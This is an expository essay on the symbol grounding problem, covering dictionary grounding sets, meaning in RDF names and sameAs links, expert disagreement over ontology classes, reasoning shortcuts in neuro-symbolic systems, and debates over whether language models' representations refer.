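Harnad argued that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. With colleagues in Montreal, he then asked how many words a learner would need to know beforehand. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne et al., 2008) treats a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. A five-word dictionary is enough to show the method, if we ignore grammatical words such as "not" and "with".

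| Word | Definition | Words the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| male | not female | female |
| female | not male | male |
| parent | one with a child | child |
| child | one with a parent | parent |
| mother | female parent | female, parent |

The learner goes through the dictionary repeatedly, each time adding every word whose definition contains only known words. Someone who starts with "male" and "child" adds "female" and "parent" on the first pass and "mother" on the second. "Male" and "child" are therefore a grounding set, a set of words from which the rest of the dictionary can be learned. Someone who starts with "male" and "female" cannot add any words, because the definition of "mother" also contains "parent".

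To find the smallest grounding set, we first delete any word that no definition uses, which here is "mother". In a larger dictionary, this leaves other words unused, so we repeat the step until no unused words are left. The remaining words are the kernel. In the example, they form two circles, one of "male" and "female" and the other of "parent" and "child".

A grounding set needs at least one word from every circle, since a learner who knows none of the words in a circle cannot learn any of them from the definitions. One word from each is also enough. If a learner is stuck, every unknown word has another unknown word in its definition. Looking these up one after another eventually leads back to an earlier word, as in the Chinese dictionary. The learner would then have found a circle of unknown words, which is impossible because they knew a word from every circle. The example therefore has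 four smallest grounding sets, each with two words.

Checking whether a given set works is quick, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds the smallest set for every possible dictionary. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) found the smallest sets for two dictionaries for learners of English and nearly the smallest for two larger dictionaries.

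| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | about 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | about 1,094 (1.3%) |

In principle, someone who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from their definitions. The publishers of the two learners' dictionaries had meant to write every definition using a list of 2,000 words. They did not keep to the list, but about a fifth as many words would have been enough.

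If people ground words through their senses, the words that the others depend on might stand for things one can see or touch. Blondin Massé and colleagues thought this a natural first hypothesis, and reported early signs that kernel words were more concrete than others and learned younger. In the later study, about three-quarters of the kernel belongs to a core of words that all lead to one another through their definitions, and whose definitions use only core words. People learn the core words youngest and use them most, but these words are no more concrete than the bulk of the dictionary. Only the rest of the kernel is more concrete, and none of the differences is very big. The results fit the idea that people learn grounding words early, but give less support to the idea that these are mostly words for perceptible things.

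The calculation also isn't a theory of how people learn. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think it "almost certainly false" that anyone first learns one minimal set from experience and then everything else from definitions. They expect people to combine experience and definitions throughout their lives.

The exact figures depend on some large simplifications. The researchers kept only the most common meaning of each word as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Blondin Massé and colleagues had illustrated the problem with Longman's definition of the musical term "dominant", which uses the word "scale", a word with 16 meanings in that dictionary. Assuming the most common meaning of "scale" can create circles that aren't there or hide ones that are, so the figures could be too high or too low.

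Another simplification makes the figures too low. The method counts a word as learned once the learner knows the words in its definition, even if the definition is inadequate. For example, "not male" is true of stones as well as females, so a learner given that definition of "female" would already need to know what sort of thing the word applies to. Blondin Massé and colleagues write that "only the senses can reach the referent."

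### Graphs of concepts instead of words

In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) tried to deal with multiple meanings by translating each definition into an abstract meaning representation. This is a graph of concepts and their relations, in which many concepts have numbers to distinguish their senses. For example, "admonish-01" means to persuade with a warning, and "admonish-02" means to scold. Sentences that mean the same should get the same graph even if their wording differs.

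They applied this to eight dictionaries and compared the results with ordinary graphs of words. The kernel was larger in the new graphs for seven of the eight dictionaries. For Merriam-Webster, it grew from 9,070 of 97,495 words (9 per cent) to 13,495 of 59,411 concepts (23 per cent). The researchers suggest that the new graphs capture more of the relations between definitions.

However, they ended up with only 59,411 of Merriam-Webster's 301,240 definitions, a total that counts every meaning of each word. The software failed to produce a usable graph for 54,717. Most of the other missing definitions dropped out because the software had given several meanings the same label, and the researchers kept only one meaning per label. The translation was supposed to separate those meanings, so this is a serious weakness, and it makes the change in the kernel's size hard to interpret.

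Goulet and colleagues simplified the graphs in ways that make smallest grounding sets easier to calculate without changing the answer. They did not then calculate the sets, but looked at which concepts remained. These tended to be learned young and were more abstract than the rest, which agrees with the earlier finding that the words at the centre of a dictionary are not especially concrete.

### Undefined terms

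The translation also introduced concepts that the dictionary never defines. The researchers removed 6,010 undefined concepts from the Merriam-Webster graph, compared with 328 undefined words from the ordinary graph. No one can learn an undefined word from definitions, so every grounding set must include it.

Ontologies leave terms undefined on purpose, which dictionaries try to avoid. The editors of SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology for health records, mark each concept as either sufficiently defined or primitive. A primitive concept may still have axioms, for instance that it is a kind of infection, but these give only necessary conditions, which narrow down what the concept could be without identifying the specific infection.

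We can apply the Montreal group's method to the small ontology of chairs from Barton and colleagues. A reader has to know its two primitive terms, "function" and "inheres in", and one of the two terms with circular definitions, "chair" and "chair function". The reader therefore has to learn three of the four terms outside the ontology, although two of the four have definitions. In any ontology, the number of primitive terms is only a minimum for the number of terms readers must already know, because some definitions may be circular.

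In practice readers get most of these terms from English labels, which is why it matters how much a name conveys.

### What names reveal

McDermott had removed the names from a program to see what was left. In *Are Names Meaningful?*, De Rooij, Beek and colleagues (2016) instead measured what names add. They start with two example sets of triples that have the same structure.

| Readable names | Scrambled names |
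|---|---|
| item1024 – type – Tent | jufn1024 – ko9sap – Ufou |
| item1024 – soldAt – shop72 | jufn1024 – tmffqt – aHup |
| shop72 – type – Store | aHup – ko9sap – 70342 |

Anyone who reads the left-hand column will assume that a shop sells a tent, but nothing in the formal semantics supports this. The triples could be about a dinosaur walking through a shallow lake. A name's social meaning is what it conveys to human readers beyond its formal semantics.

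A program cannot measure directly what a reader understands. The researchers therefore used two substitutes, the classes that the data assign to a thing and the properties that the data record for it. They asked whether a thing's IRI helps to predict either of them. The standard measure for this is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = E[log₂ P(X,Y) − log₂ (P(X) · P(Y))]

Here X is the name, Y is the set of classes or properties, and E is the average over all the things in the dataset. Suppose half the things are tents with names beginning with "item", and half are stores with names beginning with "shop". The probability that a thing is a tent and has an "item" name is ½, but it would be ½ × ½ = ¼ if names and classes were unrelated. The first probability is twice the second, and the same is true for stores, so the mutual information is 1 bit, enough to decide between two equally likely options.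 With randomly assigned names, it would be close to 0.

Real names are harder to handle because most of them belong to only one thing, so one cannot count how often "item1024" turns out to be a tent. The researchers grouped names that begin in the same way, and tested whether the groups helped. A simplified version of their test, with ten tents and ten stores named as above, goes like this:

1. If the names carry no information, the best we can do is to give each class its overall frequency, which is ½. The probability of the actual list of 20 classes is then (½)²⁰, about one in a million.
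2. The alternative model looks at how the name begins. If it has already seen n things in a group, and all of them were tents, it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being a tent. For all ten tents, that makes ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 10/11 = 1/11. The stores also get 1/11, so the probability of the whole list is 1/121.
3. The likelihood ratio Λ is the first probability divided by the second, which is about 0.0001.

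A small ratio is evidence that the names carry information. If they carried none, 1/Λ would average at most 1, so it would reach 100 at most once in a hundred times. Any ratio below 0.01 is therefore significant at the 1 per cent level. The researchers used a more elaborate model and tried many ways of grouping the names, but their reasoning was the same.

The calculation also gives an estimate of how much information the names supply. Recording the classes of the 20 things takes 20 bits without the names and log₂ 121, or about 7 bits, with them, so the names supply about 65 per cent of the information.

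De Rooij and colleagues ran their test on 544,504 datasets from the web, with between 1 and 129,870 triples each. For datasets with at least several hundred triples, they could usually reject the hypothesis that names carry no information. In many datasets with more than 1,000 triples, over half of the information about classes or properties could be predicted from names, and sometimes nearly all of it. Names were less predictive in datasets where the things described were very varied, perhaps because the model was too simple for those datasets.

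A negative result does not show that names are meaningless, because a small dataset may not contain enough evidence, and a name that looks random could be an encrypted version of an informative one. The researchers therefore present their figures as a lower bound.

These results are a lower bound on how well names predict the rest of the data, which is different from how much an English reader learns from the names. Suppose we replace every letter in every name with the next letter of the alphabet, so that "item1024" becomes "jufn1024", as in the scrambled example. Names that began the same way still do, so the groups are the same and the test gives the same result, but no reader would now think of a tent. The experiment shows that people name things systematically. The names are also clearly informative to readers, as we can see by looking at them, but the test doesn't measure this.

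### A footnote about London

In a footnote, de Rooij and colleagues state that under RDF's official semantics, an IRI for London refers to the IRI itself, not the city. They attribute this to a Herbrand universe, a domain made up of names. If they were right, every RDF dataset would be about strings under the official semantics.

The standard does not support them. W3C's *RDF 1.1 Semantics* (2014), which was in force at the time, allows the domain of an interpretation to be any non-empty set. A Herbrand interpretation appears in an appendix, but only as a step in a proof about entailment. Elsewhere the document gives the example of an IRI that refers to Mount Everest, and states that the referent is the mountain and not the IRI. The definition of the domain is the same in W3C's 2026 draft, and the companion document on concepts states that an IRI can denote physical things. So a domain of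 names, as in Herbrand's model of the cat ontology, is one of many that the standard allows, and the standard gives it no priority over a domain that contains London.

The footnote also concludes, correctly, that the two sets of triples about the tent do not have the same models, but the reason is simpler than the one it gives. An interpretation can give "item1024" and "jufn1024" different referents, so it can make one set true and the other false. W3C proves that, under the basic semantics, a set of triples never entails a triple containing an IRI that the set does not mention. The two sets do share their structure, so any model of one becomes a model of the other if we give each new name the referent of the old name it replaces. None of this affects the experiment, which relies only on the names and the triples.

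### Claims that two names denote one thing

OWL has a property, "sameAs", for stating that two IRIs denote the same thing. A program may then apply every statement about one to the other. This follows from Leibniz's law that if a and b are identical, whatever is true of a is true of b.

People use the "sameAs" property much more loosely than its meaning of identity allows. In their slides *Empirical Semantics*, Beek and van Harmelen point to Berners-Lee's advice that publishers include links to other IRIs so that people can discover more. "SameAs" is a convenient way to do this, even when the two things are only related. They add that anyone on the Semantic Web can state that any two things are identical, and that people do this in practice.

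The slides show a cluster of IRIs that such statements have joined under the name "Barack Obama". Software splits the cluster into four groups, which the slides label person, senator, president and government. A government is certainly not a person, but if one dataset records that Obama was born in 1961 and another that his administration took office in 2009, a program that treats the two as identical will infer that the administration was born in 1961.

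One false identity statement can imply many others because identity passes from link to link. If six IRIs denote the man and five denote the government, one link between the groups gives 6 × 5 = 30 false identities. Longer chains are also more likely to include an error. If one link in a hundred were false, and the errors were independent, a chain of 69 links would be more likely than not to contain a false link.

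Beek and colleagues have collected about 500 million identity statements and worked out everything that follows from them by chaining. With other colleagues, they have also used the structure of the resulting networks to look for errors. This is plausible because a lone link between two tightly connected groups is more suspect than one of many links within a group. But the method can only suggest which links to check, and someone still has to decide whether each one is correct. For instance, an IRI for Senator Obama and one for President Obama identify the same thing if both stand for the man, but not if each stands for him during his years in that office. Any figure for how many identity statements are false depends on such decisions.

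Halpin (2008) gave an example in which neither side has made a mistake. Two people both count the Eiffel Tower as a monument, but only one counts Edinburgh Castle. If somebody declares their two terms identical, the other person's data will imply that the castle is a monument too. The difference would not matter if they were arranging to meet at the large monument in the middle of town, because both count the statue of David Hume there. People can leave such differences unsettled until they matter, but declaring the terms identical removes them at once.

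A weaker relation would often be enough. SKOS, a W3C standard for vocabularies, has an "exactMatch" property that links concepts people can use interchangeably in many kinds of search. A search engine can follow such a link without a reasoner treating the two concepts as one.

People also write axioms whose formal meaning is plainly not what they intended. Beek and van Harmelen found an example in BioPortal, a collection of biomedical ontologies, where three axioms give the property "has_event" the domains "person", "event" and "disease". Whoever wrote them presumably meant that a person, an event or a disease can have an event. Under RDF Schema, however, the axioms entail that whatever has an event is a person, an event and a disease all at once. Beek and van Harmelen describe the axioms as formally incorrect but not meaningless, which seems right, since most readers would correct them without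 noticing, although a reasoner would apply them as written.

### Do experts apply the same terms to the same things?

Readers can make up for what an ontology leaves out only if they all fill the gaps in the same way. Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, using the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a top-level ontology of the kind Guarino recommended. BFO has classes such as "object", "process" and "role", and many biomedical ontologies place their own terms under it. Its classes are meant to be mutually exclusive, and it takes the realist approach that Barry Smith argued for. Each thing should therefore have one right place, whatever the purpose of the ontology.

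The researchers invited 16 BFO contributors to take a survey. The eight who completed it rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average. Each assigned 46 travel-related things to BFO classes after reading a sentence about each thing. For example, the sentence for "drinking a beer" was "I like drinking a beer with my pizza." The researchers chose the things to represent 23 of BFO's 39 classes, and avoided words in the sentences that would give away the answer.

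On average, 51 per cent of the experts chose the class that the researchers had in mind, and 69 per cent chose the most popular class. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, since no class can get more votes than the most popular one. The experts gave an average of 2.65 different answers for each thing.

| Thing | Researchers' class | Experts' most common class | Experts who agreed with the researchers |
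|---|---|---|---|
| bus driver | role | role | 8 of 8 |
| bus | object | object | 7 of 8 |
| "moment" | spatiotemporal instant | temporal instant | 2 of 8 |
| clubbing | process aggregate | process | none |
| vacation location | spatial region | site | none |

Some of this agreement could be due to chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that. It takes the share of pairs of experts who agree, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. For clubbing, seven experts chose "process" and one chose something else, so 21 of the 28 pairs agreed. Over the whole survey, kappa was 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

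Many of the disagreements were narrow. If an answer gets partial credit for sharing more general classes with the researchers' choice, the score rises from 51 to 70 per cent. For clubbing, the researchers thought of many people each dancing separately, which is an aggregate of processes. They suspected that the experts thought of one crowd dancing to the same music in one place, which is a single process, so more knowledge of nightclubs would not settle the disagreement.

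The experts did well on some abstract terms. All eight recognised the roles, the dispositions (such as a tendency to be bitten by mosquitoes) and the groups of objects. "Object" caused little trouble despite being so general. Most of the complete failures involved regions of space or of space and time. One expert explained that a vacation location cannot be a spatial region because BFO treats space as fixed, so a resort moves through different regions as the Earth moves. Stevens and colleagues thought such cases hard to resolve because BFO does not specify what space is fixed relative to.

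Practice seems to improve agreement only somewhat. Classes that appear in more of the biomedical ontologies had higher agreement, with a correlation of 0.52. The experts tended to be less confident about the things they disagreed on, so an ontology's editors could ask them where a second opinion is needed.

The study has limits. The sample was only eight people, though that was half of those invited, and most classes had only two examples. All the experts saw the questions in the same order, and their answers matched the researchers' less well in the second half, either because they were tired or because those questions were harder. Ontologists can normally ask a specialist what a term means, but here they had to rely on one sentence. The researchers also accept that some of their own answers may have been wrong. Even so, the participants knew BFO's definitions well and were working with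 everyday things, so biologists who use BFO only occasionally would probably agree less.

A reasoner can at least detect disagreements of this kind. If one travel ontology classifies a resort as a site and another classifies it as a spatial region, combining them can produce a contradiction, because nothing can be both. The reasoner cannot determine which classification is right, so the developers still have to discuss what they meant by "resort".

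## 2018 to 2026: neural networks and language models

A neural network can attach an ontology's terms to the wrong things without producing any contradiction for a reasoner to report.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Neuro-symbolic systems join a neural network to fixed logical knowledge. The network turns an image into symbols, and an inference layer applies rules to the symbols to reach an answer. This design is close to the hybrid Harnad proposed in 1990, except in how the network learns. Harnad's network received feedback on the names it gave things. Designers of neuro-symbolic systems usually give feedback only on the final answer, because labelling everything in every image is expensive.

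Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the failure this allows, which they call a reasoning shortcut. The network's answers are right and comply with every rule, but its symbols stand for the wrong things. In a standard test from 2018, the network learns to add two handwritten digits from pictures labelled only with their sum.

Suppose the pictures show a 4 and a 5. For the first picture, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "4" and 0.1 to "3". For the second, it gives 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "6". The inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that make 9:

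P(sum is 9) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Training pushes this figure towards 1. The network can achieve this by raising its probabilities for 4 and 5 towards 1, or those for 3 and 6. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on where the network starts and how it learns.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network classifies each picture of a digit separately and can label it as any digit from 0 to 9, ten pairs of labels give the correct first sum and six give the correct second sum. That makes 60 ways to label the four pictures, and 59 of them are wrong. More training data reduce the number of wrong labelings.

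| Training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| The two sums, and the products 20 and 6 | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The two sums, 5 + 5 = 10, and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues incorrectly state that the sums and products together leave only the correct reading. Order makes no difference to either operation, so a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets 9 and 20. It can swap 2 and 3 in the same way.

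### When shortcuts exist

The formal condition uses three things. Let g be what an image really shows, α(g) the symbols that the network produces for it, and β(c) the answer that the rules give for symbols c. A shortcut is any α that the network could learn, other than the correct one, for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

If each image is unambiguous and the rules give one answer for each set of symbols, the number of shortcuts is the number of αs that meet this condition, minus one for the correct reading. This count covers only networks that give definite readings. For the usual probabilistic systems, however, a count of zero also rules out mixtures of readings, so a network that learns to answer perfectly must have the right symbols.

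In the smallest interesting case, the task is to tell whether two bits differ. A network that reads both bits together could assign any of four readings (00, 01, 10 or 11) to each of four images, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments. Two readings of each image lead to the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 assignments fit. One of these is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network must read each bit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1. Addition has no such shortcut once the data include every digit added to itself, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

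The numbers grow quickly in more realistic cases. Suppose a car may go only if the light is green, no red light is showing and no pedestrian is in the road. Of the eight combinations of these three conditions, seven require the car to stop. A network that reads the whole scene at once could interpret each of those seven as any of the seven, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 possible mappings. Only one of them is correct, but the car would stop whenever it should under all of them.

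Such a car might apply the label "red light" to pedestrians as well as red lights. This does no harm until someone changes the rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with pedestrians in front of it. Even before the change, when the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would mention a red light that was not there.

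### Which remedies work

Nobody can detect a shortcut from the accuracy of the answers alone. Marconato and colleagues report that shortcuts appear repeatedly in published benchmarks, though it is hard to tell how common they are in practice. They compare remedies on digit sums, two sets of visual puzzles (Kandinsky and CLEVR), and a dataset of dashcam images. In the table, "yes" means the remedy prevented all shortcuts, and a dash means there is no result.

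| Remedy | Digit sums | Kandinsky | CLEVR | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols in the training images | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Anchor each symbol to a few labelled examples | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Train on several tasks at once | yes | – | – | – |
| Require the symbols to be enough to redraw the image | yes | – | – | – |
| Work back from the answer to likely symbols | yes | – | – | no |
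| Discourage the network from overusing a few symbols | – | – | – | no |
| Process each object separately | – | no | – | – |

Labels work best, but a person has to supply them, which Taddeo and Floridi wanted to avoid. Even labels fail on the driving images, where a flexible network can fit the combinations people have labelled and still misread the others. Redrawing the image helps only when the network has treated two different things as the same. In the example with two sums, it would exclude the 24 readings that give two different digits the same name, leaving 36.

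An easier approach is to let some shortcuts remain and try to locate them. Engineers train five to ten networks to give the same answers while encouraging differences in how they use their symbols. In the driving task, the networks use the green-light symbol in the same way, because the rules allow it only one meaning, but they differ in how they use the symbols for red lights and pedestrians. People can then label only the doubtful symbols.

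### Shortcuts and permutations

Shortcuts resemble the permutations that defeated Hayes's proposal, since both change what the symbols stand for without affecting anything that anyone checks. But a permutation changes the referents of all the terms at once, so no additional axiom can exclude it. A shortcut changes only what the symbols in the middle of the system stand for. The images at one end and the correct answers at the other stay fixed, much as the flashes did in the neutrino example, so more data can exclude shortcuts. In the digit example, two more sums exclude all 59 shortcuts. A shortcut can also use one symbol for different kinds of thing, as when "red light" covers pedestrians, whereas a permutation always keeps different things apart.

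Removing every shortcut makes the network's symbols agree with the designers' labels, but it does not explain how the labels got their meaning. The labels still depend for their meaning on designers who can read digits and recognise pedestrians.

### Five kinds of grounding

A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, and it makes these predictions by computing with vectors. It has no layer of named symbols that people can check. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's question also arises for vectors, because a model trained on text has access only to numbers that reflect how words occur together.

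Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the worry that a language model's output has meaning only for its users with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the language models of 2023 often gave plausible answers to such questions, so the doubt about meaning cannot depend on the models failing to answer them.

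Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière sort into five kinds.

| Kind | What the word "dog" is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own images, sounds or movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what two speakers have agreed to mean by "dog" |
| Epistemic | stored facts about dogs |

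They argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open how the second representation comes to be about anything. Against relational grounding, they add that countless networks of words are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. An ontology's axioms provide relational grounding, and its recorded facts can provide epistemic grounding, but on this view these don't answer Harnad's question.

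The argument is weakest against Harnad's own proposal. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat his horse detector as one more representation, but it was meant to respond to horses, which is a connection to the world. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the 2026 version of their paper recognises direct contact between sensors and the world as a further sense of "sensorimotor", but holds that a system can do without this contact as well.

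To separate sensing from reference, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. It would link the word "football" to many sensations, such as the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. But it would never have had contact with a football itself, only with other people's records, much as a language model has only other people's sentences.

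### Can training on text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can meet the requirements for reference all the same. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, summarised the requirements as two conditions:

1. An internal state of the system carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
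2. Evolution, learning or training has selected that state because it carries this information.

The second condition makes error possible, because a state whose function is to indicate fire can fail to do so. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so it cannot misrepresent fire.

Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world produce it. Our own knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also depends on long causal chains. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, further training that makes a chatbot's answers more helpful and accurate. Suppose this training rewards the answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. The model's internal states that lead to this answer persist because they carry information about Australia, and their success depends on facts about Australia, not just on patterns in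 text.

Raters reward what they believe, which is a problem because if they all thought the capital of Australia was Sydney, training would select states that agreed with them. Defenders can reply that raters' beliefs mostly depend on the facts, but this adds people's beliefs as another step between the facts and the model. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) objects that fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. Earlier GPT models showed similar abilities with meaning without such training. This objection matters less if training can give an existing state a new function without changing the state, which the second condition seems to allow.

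Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, and these states affect which moves the models predict. The text these models train on is a complete record of each game, whereas ordinary prose describes the world only in part.

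In experiments published in 2022, researchers drew small grids out of text characters, gave GPT-3 a few examples of directions such as "left" or "north", and tested it on others. GPT-3 could work out the remaining directions, even in rotated grids, which shows that text contains the relations among these words. Those relations fitted every rotation equally well, so the examples had to determine which one applied. The examples connected the words to positions in a grid of characters, and connecting "north" to the actual north would take something else, such as a compass.

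A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose settings an engineer also adjusts until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need a deep difference, because they don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything or has a mind. But the comparison shows how modest their kind of meaning is. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026), Cojocariu agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

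### Borrowed meaning

Luciano Floridi, who with Taddeo had set the strict condition on designers, reached the opposite conclusion about language models. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that these models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit text that people have already grounded.

They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person consults reliable material and interprets it, arriving at a set of claims P_human. The other route is to type a prompt into a model and interpret the output, which gives a set P_AI. The model succeeds when

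P_AI ⊆ P_human

so that it makes no claim which a well-informed person could not have drawn from the sources. A claim outside P_human is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. A claim inside it can still be false, if the sources are wrong.

The framework also covers ambiguous prompts. Suppose two people type "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", one thinking of the tower in France and the other of the copy in Texas. The model receives the same string from each, so the only answers that are safe for both are those in both P_human sets, for instance that the tower is in a place called Paris.

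People connect to the world directly through experience, but the model's route has no such connection. It starts with a person's prompt and ends with a person's interpretation. The argument about grounding depends on this difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this description of a text-only model, since they also say that its links to the world run through people. The disagreement is about whether an indirect link can give the model's own states a meaning. The diagram cannot settle this, because meaning appears in it only at the last step, where the user reads the output.

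The premise also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Leading models in 2026 process images and act as agents, running code and using other programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, the robot's position and the movements it makes. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot change the world as intended. On their account, merely adding a camera or a robot body to a finished language model would not produce such states, because training would not have selected any state for its connection to the world.

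Harnad thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point, because a system cannot get the meanings of all its words from other words. He also thinks that people ground a chatbot's words in their own experience when they read its answers, a view close to that of Floridi and colleagues.

### Do relations among words suffice?

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) rejects the demand for grounding, following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to master its relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. Borchmann compares the model to a calculator, which we trust without asking whether it knows what 1 + 2 means.

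This is a reasonable test of whether a model is useful, and it works better for "justice" than for "cat". Mańczak himself noticed a gap in it as an account of meaning. He held that most words can be defined through others, but that the meaning of some has to be taken as self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics. The Montreal researchers counted these words in dictionaries. People may find the meaning of these words self-evident because of what they have seen and done, but it is not clear what would make it self-evident to a model.

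Rhee takes a middle position, arguing that a system can have part of what reference involves without having all of it. A person's use of "Paris" depends on a profile of descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of accepting correction. Language models lack a person's memories and perceptions, but training on text can give them a usable part of the profile. They can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, for example. Rhee calls this a derivative form of reference and cites, as indirect evidence, internal features that respond to particular people, places or facts.

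This builds on work that applies Kripke's chain of speakers to language models. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of use that ties them to their referents. Steffen Koch argues that models can inherit the reference of names through that history, but this depends on whether training can take the place of a speaker's intention to keep the referent. Rhee adds an account of how a model could use what it inherits. But the inherited part of the profile consists of relations among words, which a permutation would preserve, so the history still has to supply the referent.

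A model's states might also be about something that people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this possibility because models learn under such different pressures from ours. As in a reasoning shortcut, a state that we label "dog" might track some other feature that served equally well in training, and we would discover the difference only when an input contained one without the other.

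### Ontologies with nonsense names

Researchers have tried McDermott's renaming test on language models. Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, took concepts from WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, and produced matching texts, one set in English and one with gibberish terms. They asked models to extract relations between the concepts and arrange the concepts in a taxonomy.

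If a model worked only from the relations described in the text, replacing the names with gibberish should make no difference. The models available at the time adapted to the gibberish to some extent, but they did not reason consistently about how the concepts were related. They relied on what they had already learned about English words. Fine-tuning improved their performance, even on arbitrary terms they had never encountered.

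So a language model that completes an ontology may be using the labels more than the axioms, like the human readers in earlier sections. This helps when the labels are accurate but can mislead the model when a specialist uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense. The results come from 2024 models, which are several generations old, and do not show how well current ones would do. Even a perfect score on gibberish would be evidence that a model reasons well about structure, as ordinary OWL reasoners always have, but the terms would remain as ungrounded as G1073.

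### What engineers mean by "grounded"

Engineers now often say that they "ground" a language model in an ontology or a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts stored as linked statements. This reverses the older usage, in which the ontology itself needed grounding. The newer usage refers to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, an idea they trace back to expert systems such as MYCIN, which searched a store of medical facts and rules to suggest diagnoses.

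Typically, a program retrieves statements relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model writes an answer, and a second program may check it against the same statements. An answer is grounded in this sense if the statements support it. Floridi and colleagues recommend such tools and verification to increase the number of questions on which a model succeeds.

If a hospital's knowledge graph states that patients taking drug D_12 should not take aspirin, checking a language model's output against the graph will catch a recommendation to take the two together. A doctor can also inspect the graph, but has nothing to inspect when a model answers without a source.

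But the check compares one set of statements with another. The neuro-symbolic car also satisfied all its rules while using "red light" for pedestrians. If the hospital's pharmacy has put the label D_12 on bottles of a different drug, the model's answer will agree with a consistent graph, and the patient will still receive the wrong medicine. Somebody has to test the bottles' contents to find that mistake.
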